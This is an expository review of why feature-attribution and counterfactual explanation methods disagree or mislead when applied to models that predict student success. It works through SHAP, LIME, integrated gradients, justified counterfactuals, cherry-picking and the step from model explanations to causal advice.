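*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes an early repair that replaces the model's output with 1 if the model puts the altered record in the same class as the student and 0 if not, then averages as before. The scores then no longer depend on the numbers that stand for the classes. But if a model outputs only 0 or 1, the new value is either the output itself or its opposite, so the scores keep the same size, and the missed deadline would still get −0.125.

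The newer, stricter function gives a set of features the value 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the deadline example, quizzes score 1 and the deadline scores 0. In the forum example, quizzes score 2/3, and videos and posting score 1/6 each. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a corrected score to be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for all others. It also requires the scores to work for outputs that aren't numbers.

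*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) says that people can safely use corrected scores for feature attribution. This is true if they want to know which features guarantee a decision. But a guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, so off-distribution combinations that no student has still affect the scores. The corrected scores also do not reflect any change that leaves the decision the same. In the earlier example of a school that flags students below 0.5, videos would get a corrected score of 0 for a student who solved the quizzes, although they raise the predicted chance.

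### What a fully specified score can answer

Sarpong and Commey draw a more favourable conclusion from many of the same problems. They argue that a score often looks wrong because nobody said which question it was answering. The question depends on the five choices in their survey, which researchers often leave unstated:

| Choice | What it settles | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be missing | SHAP |
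| Reference | which case or group to compare with | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | the route from the reference to the case | integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered copies count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | what the method passes back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They illustrate the point with a model that multiplies two features. In school terms, it outputs 1 only if a student both solved the quizzes and watched the videos. When a student who did both is compared with one who did neither, integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each feature. When the same student is compared with one who solved the quizzes but watched no videos, the method assigns 0 to quizzes and 1 to videos. Both results are correct because each explains the difference from a different comparison student.

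Sundararajan and Najmi had already argued for this kind of precision. Their preferred method, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with those of a single comparison case chosen by the user. It never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and they prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of requirements. To make the explanation more useful to a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a comparison case of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. They admit that choosing a comparison takes some thought and sometimes no choice is clearly best. Mixing features from two records can also produce a combination that no real person has.

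Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. Its items include the exact output the scores explain, the comparison data, the treatment of missing features, the number of samples and the results of at least one sanity check. A school that followed it might report that quizzes account for 0.24 of the difference between this student's predicted chance and the average for last year's class, with missing features drawn from all of last year's records. Even if that statement is exactly right, it doesn't help in deciding whether solving another quiz would raise the prediction, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to fully specified scores.

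The treatment of missing features may hardly matter in some student data, since the two schemes Padi and colleagues compared produced almost identical global rankings. But their comparison didn't fully test the conditional version. Kumar and colleagues explain that the TreeSHAP scheme that follows the trees' branches isn't set up to credit features the trees don't use. A model with hundreds of overlapping activity features would be a much harder test.

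Sarpong and Commey also apply the survey's five choices to conflicts between methods. They argue that if two methods use different references or different meanings of "missing", a difference between their scores reflects those choices and not the model. To decide whether a conflict is real, they recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing how the methods treat missing features and which baselines they use, and finally measuring how much of the difference comes from sampling error.

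## Disagreement between explanation methods

Explanation methods disagree when they give conflicting accounts of the same prediction by the same model. For example, two teachers at the same school could open the same student's record and see different reasons for the same prediction because one dashboard uses LIME and the other uses SHAP. Disagreement is separate from instability, which arises within a single method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies a different problem, since it always uses SHAP and compares models that make the same predictions.

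### Measuring disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies what they would count as a disagreement between explanations, before proposing any measures of it. Most named differences in which features are at the top (21 people), whether a feature counts for or against the outcome (19), and how the top features are ordered (18). Almost nobody cared about differences in the raw scores. All but one said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

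Take an invented student whom the school's model expects to fail. A negative score means that the feature lowers the predicted chance of passing.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes solved | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Delay before lectures | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Videos replayed | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Number of sessions | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Weekend activity | +0.05 | +0.10 |

Ranked by size, LIME's top three are quizzes, delay and replays, and SHAP's are delay, quizzes and replays. Krishna and colleagues define four measures for such lists, each a share of the top $k$ features (here $k = 3$):

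- Feature agreement counts the features that appear in both lists. All three do, so it is 1.
- Sign agreement counts those that also have the same sign. Quizzes and delay qualify but replays don't, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts those in the same position in both lists. Only replays qualify, in third place, so it is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. No feature has both, so it is 0.

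The same two explanations therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. Two other measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Over all five features, both measures are 0.9, because only quizzes and delay have swapped places. Neither measure reflects the conflict over replayed videos, which a teacher might care about most.

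The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the sizes of the scores. It ignores signs and rescales each list to add up to 1. If $P$ and $Q$ are the rescaled lists and $M$ is their average, the distance is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The measure runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no features in common. For the invented student it is 0.16, which looks like close agreement.

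### How often practitioners meet conflicts, and how they settle them

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their data covered 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features), 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features), news articles and photographs. They generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement.

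For a neural network that classified the defendants as high or low risk, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed strongly with the second. Ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

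Feature agreement was higher, but much of it could be due to chance. The researchers compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. The measure is much more informative for a model with 420 inputs, where two random top-ten lists would score about 0.02 on average.

Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, whose data had more features, and stronger still for the news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches of the image, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. These results suggest that some of the disagreement about student models could come from splitting behaviour into hundreds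 of narrow weekly features.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting charts about defendants to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which chart they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time, while gradient times input won only 7.0% of its disagreements. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

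- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One chart fitted their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for data in tables (23%).

Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Fourteen of the participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two used some other measure, such as fidelity. The paper reports the first two groups together as 86%, which is only 12 people. The study is good evidence that practitioners in 2022 knew the problem well and had no standard solution, but the percentages could easily differ in a larger group.

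### Five explainers on five online courses

Swamy and colleagues studied the question in education, using MOOCs that the Swiss university EPFL ran between 2013 and 2015. Two were versions of a signal-processing course, one in French for bachelor's students and one in English for master's students. The others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The logs covered 75,992 students, many of whom had left after a few videos. A simple model based on grades from the first two weeks could identify many of these dropouts, so the researchers removed anyone it gave more than a 99% chance of failing. That left 19,805 students, between 452 and 5,643 per course.

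The researchers trained a separate recurrent network for each course. From each course they sampled 100 students, half of whom had passed. They spread the sample evenly across the network's predicted probabilities, so it included students for whom the network gave the wrong outcome a high probability. The five explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and CEM. PermutationSHAP estimates the same values as KernelSHAP by running through the features in one order and then in reverse. The researchers used only the absolute size of the scores, so the comparison can't detect disagreements about sign.

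On the French signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features, where complete agreement would have given five and no overlap 25. The methods also disagreed about timing, with LIME placing all the importance in the second half of the course and CEM finding some features important in the first week.

To compare courses, the researchers used principal component analysis, which turns long lists of scores into points on a plane so that similar lists tend to land close together. The points clustered by explanation method, not by course. SHAP's explanations for the course on African cities looked more like its explanations for the course on microcontrollers than like LIME's for African cities. Rank correlations and Jensen-Shannon distances gave similar results. The two versions of SHAP were close, DiCE was fairly close to them, and CEM and especially LIME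 were further away. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer affects the explanation even more than the choice of course does.

One reason to think the study overstates the disagreement is that LIME reports only a few features, which the researchers give as the cause of its distance from the other methods. LIME's standard Python package keeps ten features by default. If one method gives equal scores to ten of 420 inputs and another gives equal scores to all 420, the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is about 0.96, close to the maximum. Most of that distance reflects how many features each method reports, so a fairer comparison would give every method the same number. LIME doesn't account for all the disagreement, though, because CEM's scores were also far from the rest.

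The other reason is that the courses may have been too alike. They came from one university, and their networks had the same design and used the same 42 kinds of weekly feature. If the five networks relied on similar behaviour, a faithful method should give similar explanations for all five. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a method might tend to mark certain features as important regardless of the model. That is possible, but testing it would require models known to work differently, such as networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

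### The prerequisite test

None of these comparisons shows which method is right. In a first attempt to find out, Swamy and colleagues asked the instructor of the French signal-processing course for a map of which skills depend on which. They trained new networks to predict whether a student would score above average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, using activity up to and including that week. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. The researchers expected good explanations to give high scores to activity in those earlier weeks.

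LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave high scores to some week 4 activity when explaining the week 5 predictions. The results for week 9 were much weaker. LIME missed the prerequisite weeks, PermutationSHAP gave somewhat higher scores to two assignment features in week 6, and CEM gave medium importance to one feature, time spent on videos, in weeks 5 and 6.

The success in week 5 may have little to do with prerequisites, because week 4 is also the week immediately before. Week 9 separates the two possibilities because its prerequisites are three and four weeks earlier, and there the methods mostly favoured recent activity. Swamy and colleagues likewise note that recent behaviour seemed to matter more than past behaviour.

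More fundamentally, the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the network. The skill map describes how the course is organized, which may differ from what the network learned. The network's inputs recorded clicks and time spent but did not directly measure whether students had mastered the earlier skills. If the network ignored week 6, an explanation that left that week out was correct. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest repeating the comparison on transparent models, whose true feature importances they could check.

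### Whether better models bring agreement

*Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance* (Silva, Silva and Nonato, 2024) examines when explanation methods agree. The researchers trained one neural network on records of 269 students from an online learning platform and another on records of 132 students from a Brazilian programming course. They saved each network at many points during training and applied nine explanation methods to every saved version. Agreement between the methods rose with AUC, and the correlation between agreement and AUC was above 0.8 for most combinations of agreement measure and list length. They recommend using models with an AUC of at least 0.8.

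This evidence doesn't show that accuracy causes agreement. The saved versions came from the same training runs, so anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with AUC. The test sets were also small, with roughly 20 and 40 students. Swamy and colleagues found much disagreement between explanations of networks with balanced accuracy above 90%, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement.

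### Different methods answer different questions

The main reply to all this is that two conflicting explanations can both be correct. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all do a version of the same thing. Each finds the simple model $g$ that best matches the black box $f$ around the case $x_0$:

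$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the case, drawn from the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off and match the model's outputs. SmoothGrad adds a little noise and matches the model's slopes, and plain gradients do the same with vanishingly small noise. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by varying amounts and also matches slopes.

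Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no simple model can reproduce the black box everywhere, then for any explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the black box and the best simple model. Looking for the best explanation therefore makes sense only if one specifies the neighbourhood it should cover.

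In their experiments on life expectancy and home loan data, methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced features with zeros, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. A test of faithfulness can therefore favour methods that alter inputs in the same way as the test does.

A linear model shows how far correct answers can differ. Let the predicted chance of passing be $0.2 + 0.4q + 0.2v$, where $q$ and $v$ are the shares of quizzes solved and videos watched. For a student who has solved 20% of the quizzes and watched 90% of the videos, the prediction is 0.46. The class average is 50% for both.

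| Method | What the score measures | Quizzes | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | how fast the prediction rises with more activity | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | how much the activity so far has added | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| SHAP, compared with the class | how the student differs from the average | −0.12 | +0.08 |

All three rows are right, and the first two explain the split that Krishna and colleagues found among gradient methods. For a linear model, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while gradient times input and integrated gradients return the weights multiplied by the student's values.

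### What this means for a teacher with one chart

Solving all the remaining quizzes would raise this student's prediction by 0.32, and watching all the remaining videos would raise it by 0.02. A teacher whose dashboard uses integrated gradients sees videos ranked first and may well recommend more of them. The chart correctly shows the effect of what the student has already done, but the teacher needs to know which remaining work would raise the prediction most.

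So the reply works better as a defense of the methods than as help for the teacher. Labeling every chart with what its scores measure would help, but this is easier for some methods than for others. "How this student differs from the class average" is fairly clear, at least for a linear model. LIME's score is a coefficient in a weighted regression, which is hard to connect to any question a teacher would ask. Even "how fast the prediction rises" applies only to small changes when the model isn't linear.

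Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the black box when the black box is itself a simple model. For continuous features, such as the time spent on problems, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass this test, but LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients fail it in their usual forms because they multiply the weights by the input. Integrated gradients passes without this multiplication. LIME and KernelSHAP pass for yes/no features.

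Feature type is a better reason to choose an explanation method than how recently the method was published, and most features in the MOOC models are continuous. But the rule of choosing by feature type is based only on how methods behave on models simple enough to understand without an explanation. It also leads to using plain gradients, which can change sharply between nearly identical students.

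*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a person learns about a model from an explanation, beyond what the prediction already shows. It concludes that common methods are uninformative if the person can assume little or nothing about the model, and become informative if the person knows that the model is simple or robust. Teachers who see explanations on a dashboard usually don't know whether the model has either property.

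### Conflicts that have other causes

Some explanations conflict because one is worse. Han and colleagues exclude Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM from their framework because these methods don't approximate the black box in the way it requires. Saying that different methods answer different questions therefore doesn't justify a Guided Backpropagation map that hardly changes when someone randomizes the network's weights.

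*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictive models and measures how well these perform. SHAP performed best and LIME worst, both at matching the black box and at predicting the original outcomes, with two methods that plot the average effect of each feature in between. LIME did poorly partly because its regression penalty shrinks its coefficients, so they captured useful information about the model but at the wrong scale. Refitting the coefficients changed LIME's result by more than 0.2, compared with 0.025 for SHAP.

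It can be hard to tell which cause is at work. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME respond when a numerical feature, age, becomes a set of bands. SHAP's score for age tended to change when the prediction changed (the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.76), while LIME's hardly did (about 0.10). The paper gives three possible reasons:

- LIME's score is a slope, so a shift in the overall level of the prediction needn't affect it.
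- LIME fits a straight line through a function that now moves in steps.
- LIME's results vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs, which could hide a real effect.

Only the first would be a case of methods answering different questions, and the study's design can't separate the three.

### Attempts to reconcile the methods

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to how a method treats features that act in combination and how it treats features that depend on each other. To illustrate the first, suppose the linear quiz-and-video model gains a combined effect, so that the predicted chance of passing is $0.2 + 0.4q + 0.2v + 0.1qv$ and a student who does all the quizzes and all the videos gains an extra 0.1. When a student who did both is compared with one who did neither, quizzes score 0.4 if a method ignores the combination, 0.5 if it counts the whole combination,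 and 0.45 if it splits the credit as Shapley values do. But if the comparison includes only students who watched the videos, quizzes score 0.5 under all three methods.

GRANITE applies this idea to real data by searching for groups of cases within which the methods agree. In hourly bike rental records, for example, it separated working days from other days because the hour affects demand differently on each. After three rounds of splitting, which allow up to eight groups, only 2–16% of the original disagreement remained.

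This is a good repair because it removes the conflict and gives people true information about the model. It will be harder to use on a course with a few hundred students and 420 inputs per student, where groups would soon become very small. Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, and gradual changes may require many groups. Their definition counts only disagreement that comes from the two choices, so the method wouldn't resolve differences caused by LIME's sampling or shrunken coefficients.

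Another approach is to keep the conflicting explanations and trust whatever they share. *XALIGN* (2026), which displays several methods side by side, treats agreement as a sign that a result doesn't depend on one technique, and conflict as a reason to look more closely. Lu and colleagues applied the same principle in a procedure for teachers. They predicted the results of 244 students on a data-structures course from up to 42 assessments, and explained the predictions using DiCE and a gradient version of SHAP. If both methods identify the same assessments for a struggling student, the teacher works on those. If they share none, the teacher chooses between SHAP, which shows what led to the prediction, and DiCE, which shows what would change it, and can check the choice against a list of assessments that matter across the class.

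Looking for agreement between methods is more practical than asking a teacher to understand neighbourhoods and loss functions, but agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Two random top-ten lists drawn from 42 assessments would share 2.4 assessments on average. Methods can also agree because they have the same weakness, as LIME and KernelSHAP may when both rely on records that no student could have. Lu and colleagues accept that two methods can find the same statistical pattern even if the assessments have no effect on success. The teacher also still has to choose between methods when they conflict.

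Developers can also train the model itself to reduce disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, explores adversarial training to make post-hoc explanations of student models more consistent, and reports interviews with 20 learning scientists about how they perceive inconsistency. Training for agreement may make the model itself easier to explain. However, developers lose a main advantage of post-hoc methods, which is that they leave the model unchanged, and agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

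### Choosing a method when interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is about situations where not everyone involved wants the most useful explanation. A developer debugging a model has every reason to want the truth about it, but a university that has rejected an applicant may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't challenge, and the university is usually the one providing it.

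Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that a university picked the wrong reason when explaining one. They used four methods to explain an income-prediction model's result for one person and got four different charts. For instance, SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while DiCE gave its largest score to the ninth.

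The reply that the methods answer different questions strengthens this worry. If each method is correct on its own terms, a school that wants to avoid complaints about its quizzes can show parents the integrated-gradients chart with videos at the top, and every number in it will be accurate. This argument is about opportunity and incentives, and isn't evidence that schools or universities do this.

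A regulator could require everyone to use the same method, but Bordt and colleagues list three things that the provider can still influence: the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. The reference data may be the easiest to adjust in a school. The student who solved 20% of the quizzes gets a SHAP score of −0.12 for quizzes when compared with the class average, but +0.04 when compared with a group who solved only 10%, so the quizzes then appear to count in the student's favour.

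## Counterfactual advice and the step from importance to cause

A counterfactual seems closer to advice than a list of scores does, because it names a change: "if you had solved the quizzes, the software would not have flagged you". A student who hears this will probably take it to mean three things:

- The model's output would change if the student's record were different.
- The student's own result would change, from a fail to a pass.
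- The student can still make the change.

The calculation supports only the claim about the model's output. In the invented quiz-and-video model, a student who has done nothing could lose the flag by solving every quiz, which would raise the prediction from 0.2 to 0.6, above the school's threshold of 0.5. But suppose past students solved the quizzes mainly because they already knew the material, and the quizzes taught them little. Solving them would then raise this student's prediction but would not change the exam result. Suppose also that one quiz closes each week and seven of the ten have closed. The student can then solve at most three, which raises the prediction only to 0.32, so the flag stays.

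The reverse can happen too. A few hours with a tutor might get the student through the exam without changing anything the model records.

The usual wording encourages the confusion. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which contains the formulation that DiCE extends, describes a counterfactual as "how the world would have to be different", but the search changes only the numbers in a record. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns of this disconnect between a model's features and real-world actions, and that resolving it takes subjective choices. For example, a student can study or copy a friend's answers to raise the share of quizzes solved, and the record looks the same either way.

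### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

A search for the nearest input that changes a model's prediction can easily end at one unlike the training data, where the model's answer may be an accident of how it was built. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes these misleading results to overfitting and excessive generalization.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a requirement that would exclude these accidents. Let $f$ be the classifier, $e$ a counterfactual and $a$ a training case that the model classifies correctly. The case $a$ justifies $e$ if $f(a) = f(e)$ and there is a continuous path $h$ from $a$ to $e$ with

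$$f(h(t)) = f(e) \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

For a model that predicts whether students pass, there must be a real student who passed, and whom the model expected to pass, whose record can be changed gradually into the counterfactual without the prediction ever switching to a fail. Nobody can check every point on a continuous path through a black box, so the researchers use a chain of points, each less than a small distance $\epsilon$ from the next, all with the same prediction.

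In one of their illustrations, a forest of three decision trees was 98% accurate on held-out data, but it predicted one class in a small square region surrounded by the other class, even though no training case of the predicted class fell there. A model that predicts whether students will pass a course might have a similar region, predicting a pass for anyone who solved about a fifth of the quizzes and posted 40 times in the forum, although no such student ever took the course. A struggling student with 30 posts would then be advised to write ten more.

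Their test looks for such pockets around a given case:

1. Find the nearest training case of the other class that the model classifies correctly. Its distance sets the size of the neighbourhood.
2. Generate many random points in the neighbourhood and keep those that the model puts in the other class.
3. Link points less than $\epsilon$ apart into clusters. Any point in the same cluster as the training case is justified.
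4. For the other clusters, widen the search to the next nearest training case, and so on. A cluster that never connects to one is unjustified.

Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. These figures sound worse than they are, because one unjustified counterfactual is enough for a case to count. On records of criminal defendants, where 81% of cases had at least one, an average of 26.6% of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On house prices with a support vector classifier, 29% of cases had at least one, and the average was 6.1%.

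Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing counterfactual methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods returned justified ones 63–100% of the time. The lowest rates came from a small dataset of flowers, while the range was 94–98% for the defendants and 84–100% for the house prices. So on realistic data, these methods mostly avoided unjustified counterfactuals even in the riskiest cases. The tests did not include DiCE or CEM, and the researchers left high-dimensional data, such as a student model with 420 inputs, to later work. They also suspect that the risk is greater for cases far from the decision boundary, because the search has to go farther. In a school, those cases would tend to be the students who most need advice.

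An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly, which is how Mothilal and colleagues defend counterfactuals in general. The model does return a pass for the student with 40 posts, and a developer should want to know that, because the pocket is a fault. A student who only wanted to get rid of the flag could also use the counterfactual, at least until the school retrained the model. But it is worthless as advice on how to pass the course, because no student with such a record ever passed. Laugel and colleagues compare an unjustified counterfactual to an explanation that a diagnostic tool gives a physician without basing it on any existing medical cases.

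A justified counterfactual can still be bad advice. Logistic regression never produces an unjustified counterfactual, because its decision boundary is flat and a straight line can connect any two points on the same side without crossing it. But its counterfactuals can still suggest that a student write 500 forum posts or take quizzes that don't teach anything.

### A benchmark on Open University students

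Cavus and Kuzilek (*The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, 2024) compared counterfactual methods on records from a course at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They excluded students who had withdrawn or had not submitted every assignment, leaving 1,108 of 2,283. A random forest with an AUC of 0.771 used 14 features to predict whether each student would pass the last assignment. The methods generated counterfactuals for the 12 students it predicted would fail.

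WhatIf looks for the most similar real students with the desired prediction. NICE also starts from similar real students, and has one version that favours closeness and another that favours few changes. MOC searches for counterfactuals that balance several goals at once. Lower is better on all five measures:

| Measure | MOC | NICE (closeness) | NICE (few changes) | WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
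| Validity: gap to the desired prediction | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proximity: distance from the student | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Sparsity: number of features changed | 1.62 | 1.95 | 1 | 8.69 |
| Minimality: changes no larger than needed | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Plausibility: distance from real data | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The version of NICE that favours few changes did best overall. Only WhatIf beat it on any measure, scoring higher on plausibility, as expected of a method that uses real students as its counterfactuals. MOC offered the most alternatives, 191 compared with 19 for the best version of NICE, but it was the only method that sometimes failed to produce the desired prediction. The difference between MOC and the other version of NICE was not statistically significant, and Cavus and Kuzilek suggest that the two might be interchangeable. The lack of a significant difference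 is weak evidence for this because the comparison used only 12 students.

The advice is more of a problem than the ranking. Cavus and Kuzilek write that they held eight features constant, including gender, disability, age and previous assessment results. The other six are the number of credits the student is taking and the number of clicks on five parts of the course site. WhatIf changed 8.69 features on average, so it cannot have obeyed the restriction. A method that did obey it could only tell a failing student to take a different number of credits or to click a different number of times. None of the five measures shows whether this would help anyone pass. Cavus and Kuzilek say that counterfactuals need features that are "actionable and causal", and they want people to check the results.

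Proximity doesn't measure effort very well either. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found, in a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, that people preferred the counterfactual with the best proximity score in only 63.81% of cases.

### Three steps from a score to useful help

*Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction* (Cohausz, 2022) describes three steps towards an explanation that can guide how a university helps a student. The university has to learn first which features mattered for the prediction, then which changes would alter the prediction, and finally what causal relationships lie behind those features.

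Cohausz gives the example of a student who is likely to drop a course, C1, while taking three others, C2, C3 and C4. All three add to the workload, but only C2 and C3 teach things that are useful in C1. LIME may show that each of the three raises the predicted risk of dropping C1, but it does not show which one the student would have to drop to change the prediction. A counterfactual might show that dropping C2 is enough. That could be true of the model and still be poor advice, since dropping C4 would cut the workload without losing anything useful for C1.

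Cohausz extends LIME to find which changes to important features would alter a prediction. Minimal Counterfactual LIME (MC-LIME) takes the features that LIME identifies as pushing the prediction towards dropout and changes them one at a time. If no single change alters the prediction, it tries pairs, then larger sets. It moves a count, such as the number of attempts, one standard deviation towards the average.

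Cohausz tested this on 10,000 artificial students with 26 yes/no features, eight of which had no effect on dropping out. A neural network predicted drop-out with 99.5% accuracy. For 302 of the 318 test students predicted to drop out, changing one feature was enough to alter the prediction. In one case, that feature was one of the eight with no effect, so changing it would alter the prediction but not the outcome.

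It happened only once, but the conditions were nearly ideal, since the network was almost perfect and Cohausz had sampled the features at random. Activity features in real data overlap, and Lu and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may then target a stand-in for the true cause.

Cohausz also applied the method to 1,738 registrations for a theoretical computer science course at the University of Mannheim. The model predicted that 26 test students would drop out, and a single change altered the prediction for 14 of them. Often the change involved another course or the choice of exam date, but for eight students a different age would have altered the prediction, and students cannot change their age. Cohausz suggests that the university could instead find out why age matters and respond with flexible timetables or childcare.

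That requires the causal step, which no explanation method supplies. In a longer version, *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), Cohausz sets out how to take it:

1. Group students whose predictions depend on similar features.
2. Use social science research and knowledge of the courses to work out how each feature might affect drop-out.
3. Draw the proposed causes as a diagram, including ones that nobody has measured, such as competence.
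4. Turn the diagram into a regression and check whether the effects have the expected signs.

On the artificial data, the regression recovered most of the true effects, but Cohausz had used knowledge of how the data were made to specify the regression. The Mannheim data show how much the advice depends on the diagram. Students who planned to sit the exam on the later of two dates were more likely to drop out. Cohausz reasons that they forget material during the extra two months, and recommends steering students towards the earlier date. But students who already feel unprepared may choose the later date, in which case moving them to the earlier one would not help and might do harm. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both imply a coefficient with the same sign.

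Some evidence supports skipping the causal step. Cohausz cites work by Mu and colleagues, who turned explanations directly into advice for students at risk of "wheel-spinning", or practising a skill without mastering it. The advice generally matched what experts would have prescribed. Experts know things about learning that are not in the data, so their agreement makes the advice plausible, but it does not show that the advice works. Mu and colleagues also noted that SHAP does not reveal causes. Cohausz points out that if a model links revising earlier material to success on a new topic, the real reason could be that some students had studied both in a previous course. In that case, revising would not help much.

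### Which counterfactual to give

Even at the level of the model, there is usually more than one counterfactual to choose from. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual methods, along with SHAP and the rule-based method Anchors, on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing 192,000 explanations. For the average case, someone with all ten counterfactual methods could find an explanation that left out a chosen feature for 99.6% of features, and one that included a chosen feature for about 62–63%.

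The 99.6% figure overstates the conflict because it is partly a result of short explanations. A counterfactual that changes only one of 14 features already leaves out 93% of them. Direct comparisons between methods are better evidence of conflict. DiCE and one version of NICE both look for close counterfactuals, but with random forests, NICE left unchanged an average of 55% of the features that DiCE changed.

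A student may have several ways to change a prediction, so two different counterfactuals don't contradict each other as two opposite scores might. Brughmans and colleagues accept that having several to choose from can help people find one they can use. Problems arise when someone else chooses which one they see. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose loan application fails. She would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work, or simply by being a man, but the lender tells her only about the income and the years of work.

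They define cherry-picking as giving any counterfactual other than the one that ranks first under the provider's own criterion. This is hard to prove because the provider can choose the criterion afterwards. In one of their examples, the top-ranked counterfactual changes gender if the criterion is the number of changed features, but leaves gender alone if the criterion is distance. Both criteria are standard. They conclude that detection is extremely limited in practice, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, and recommend setting the procedure in advance. A school could do this by publishing its method, settings and ranking criterion before the course starts.

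### From advice to action

Recent work has focused on whether students can make the recommended change. *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (2026) argues that a suggested action may have to come before an assessment, require limited effort, not depend on changing fixed traits, and match the available teaching resources. It aims to express these conditions so that a computer can check them. Such checks would catch the advice to solve quizzes that have already closed, but not advice to solve open quizzes that teach nothing.

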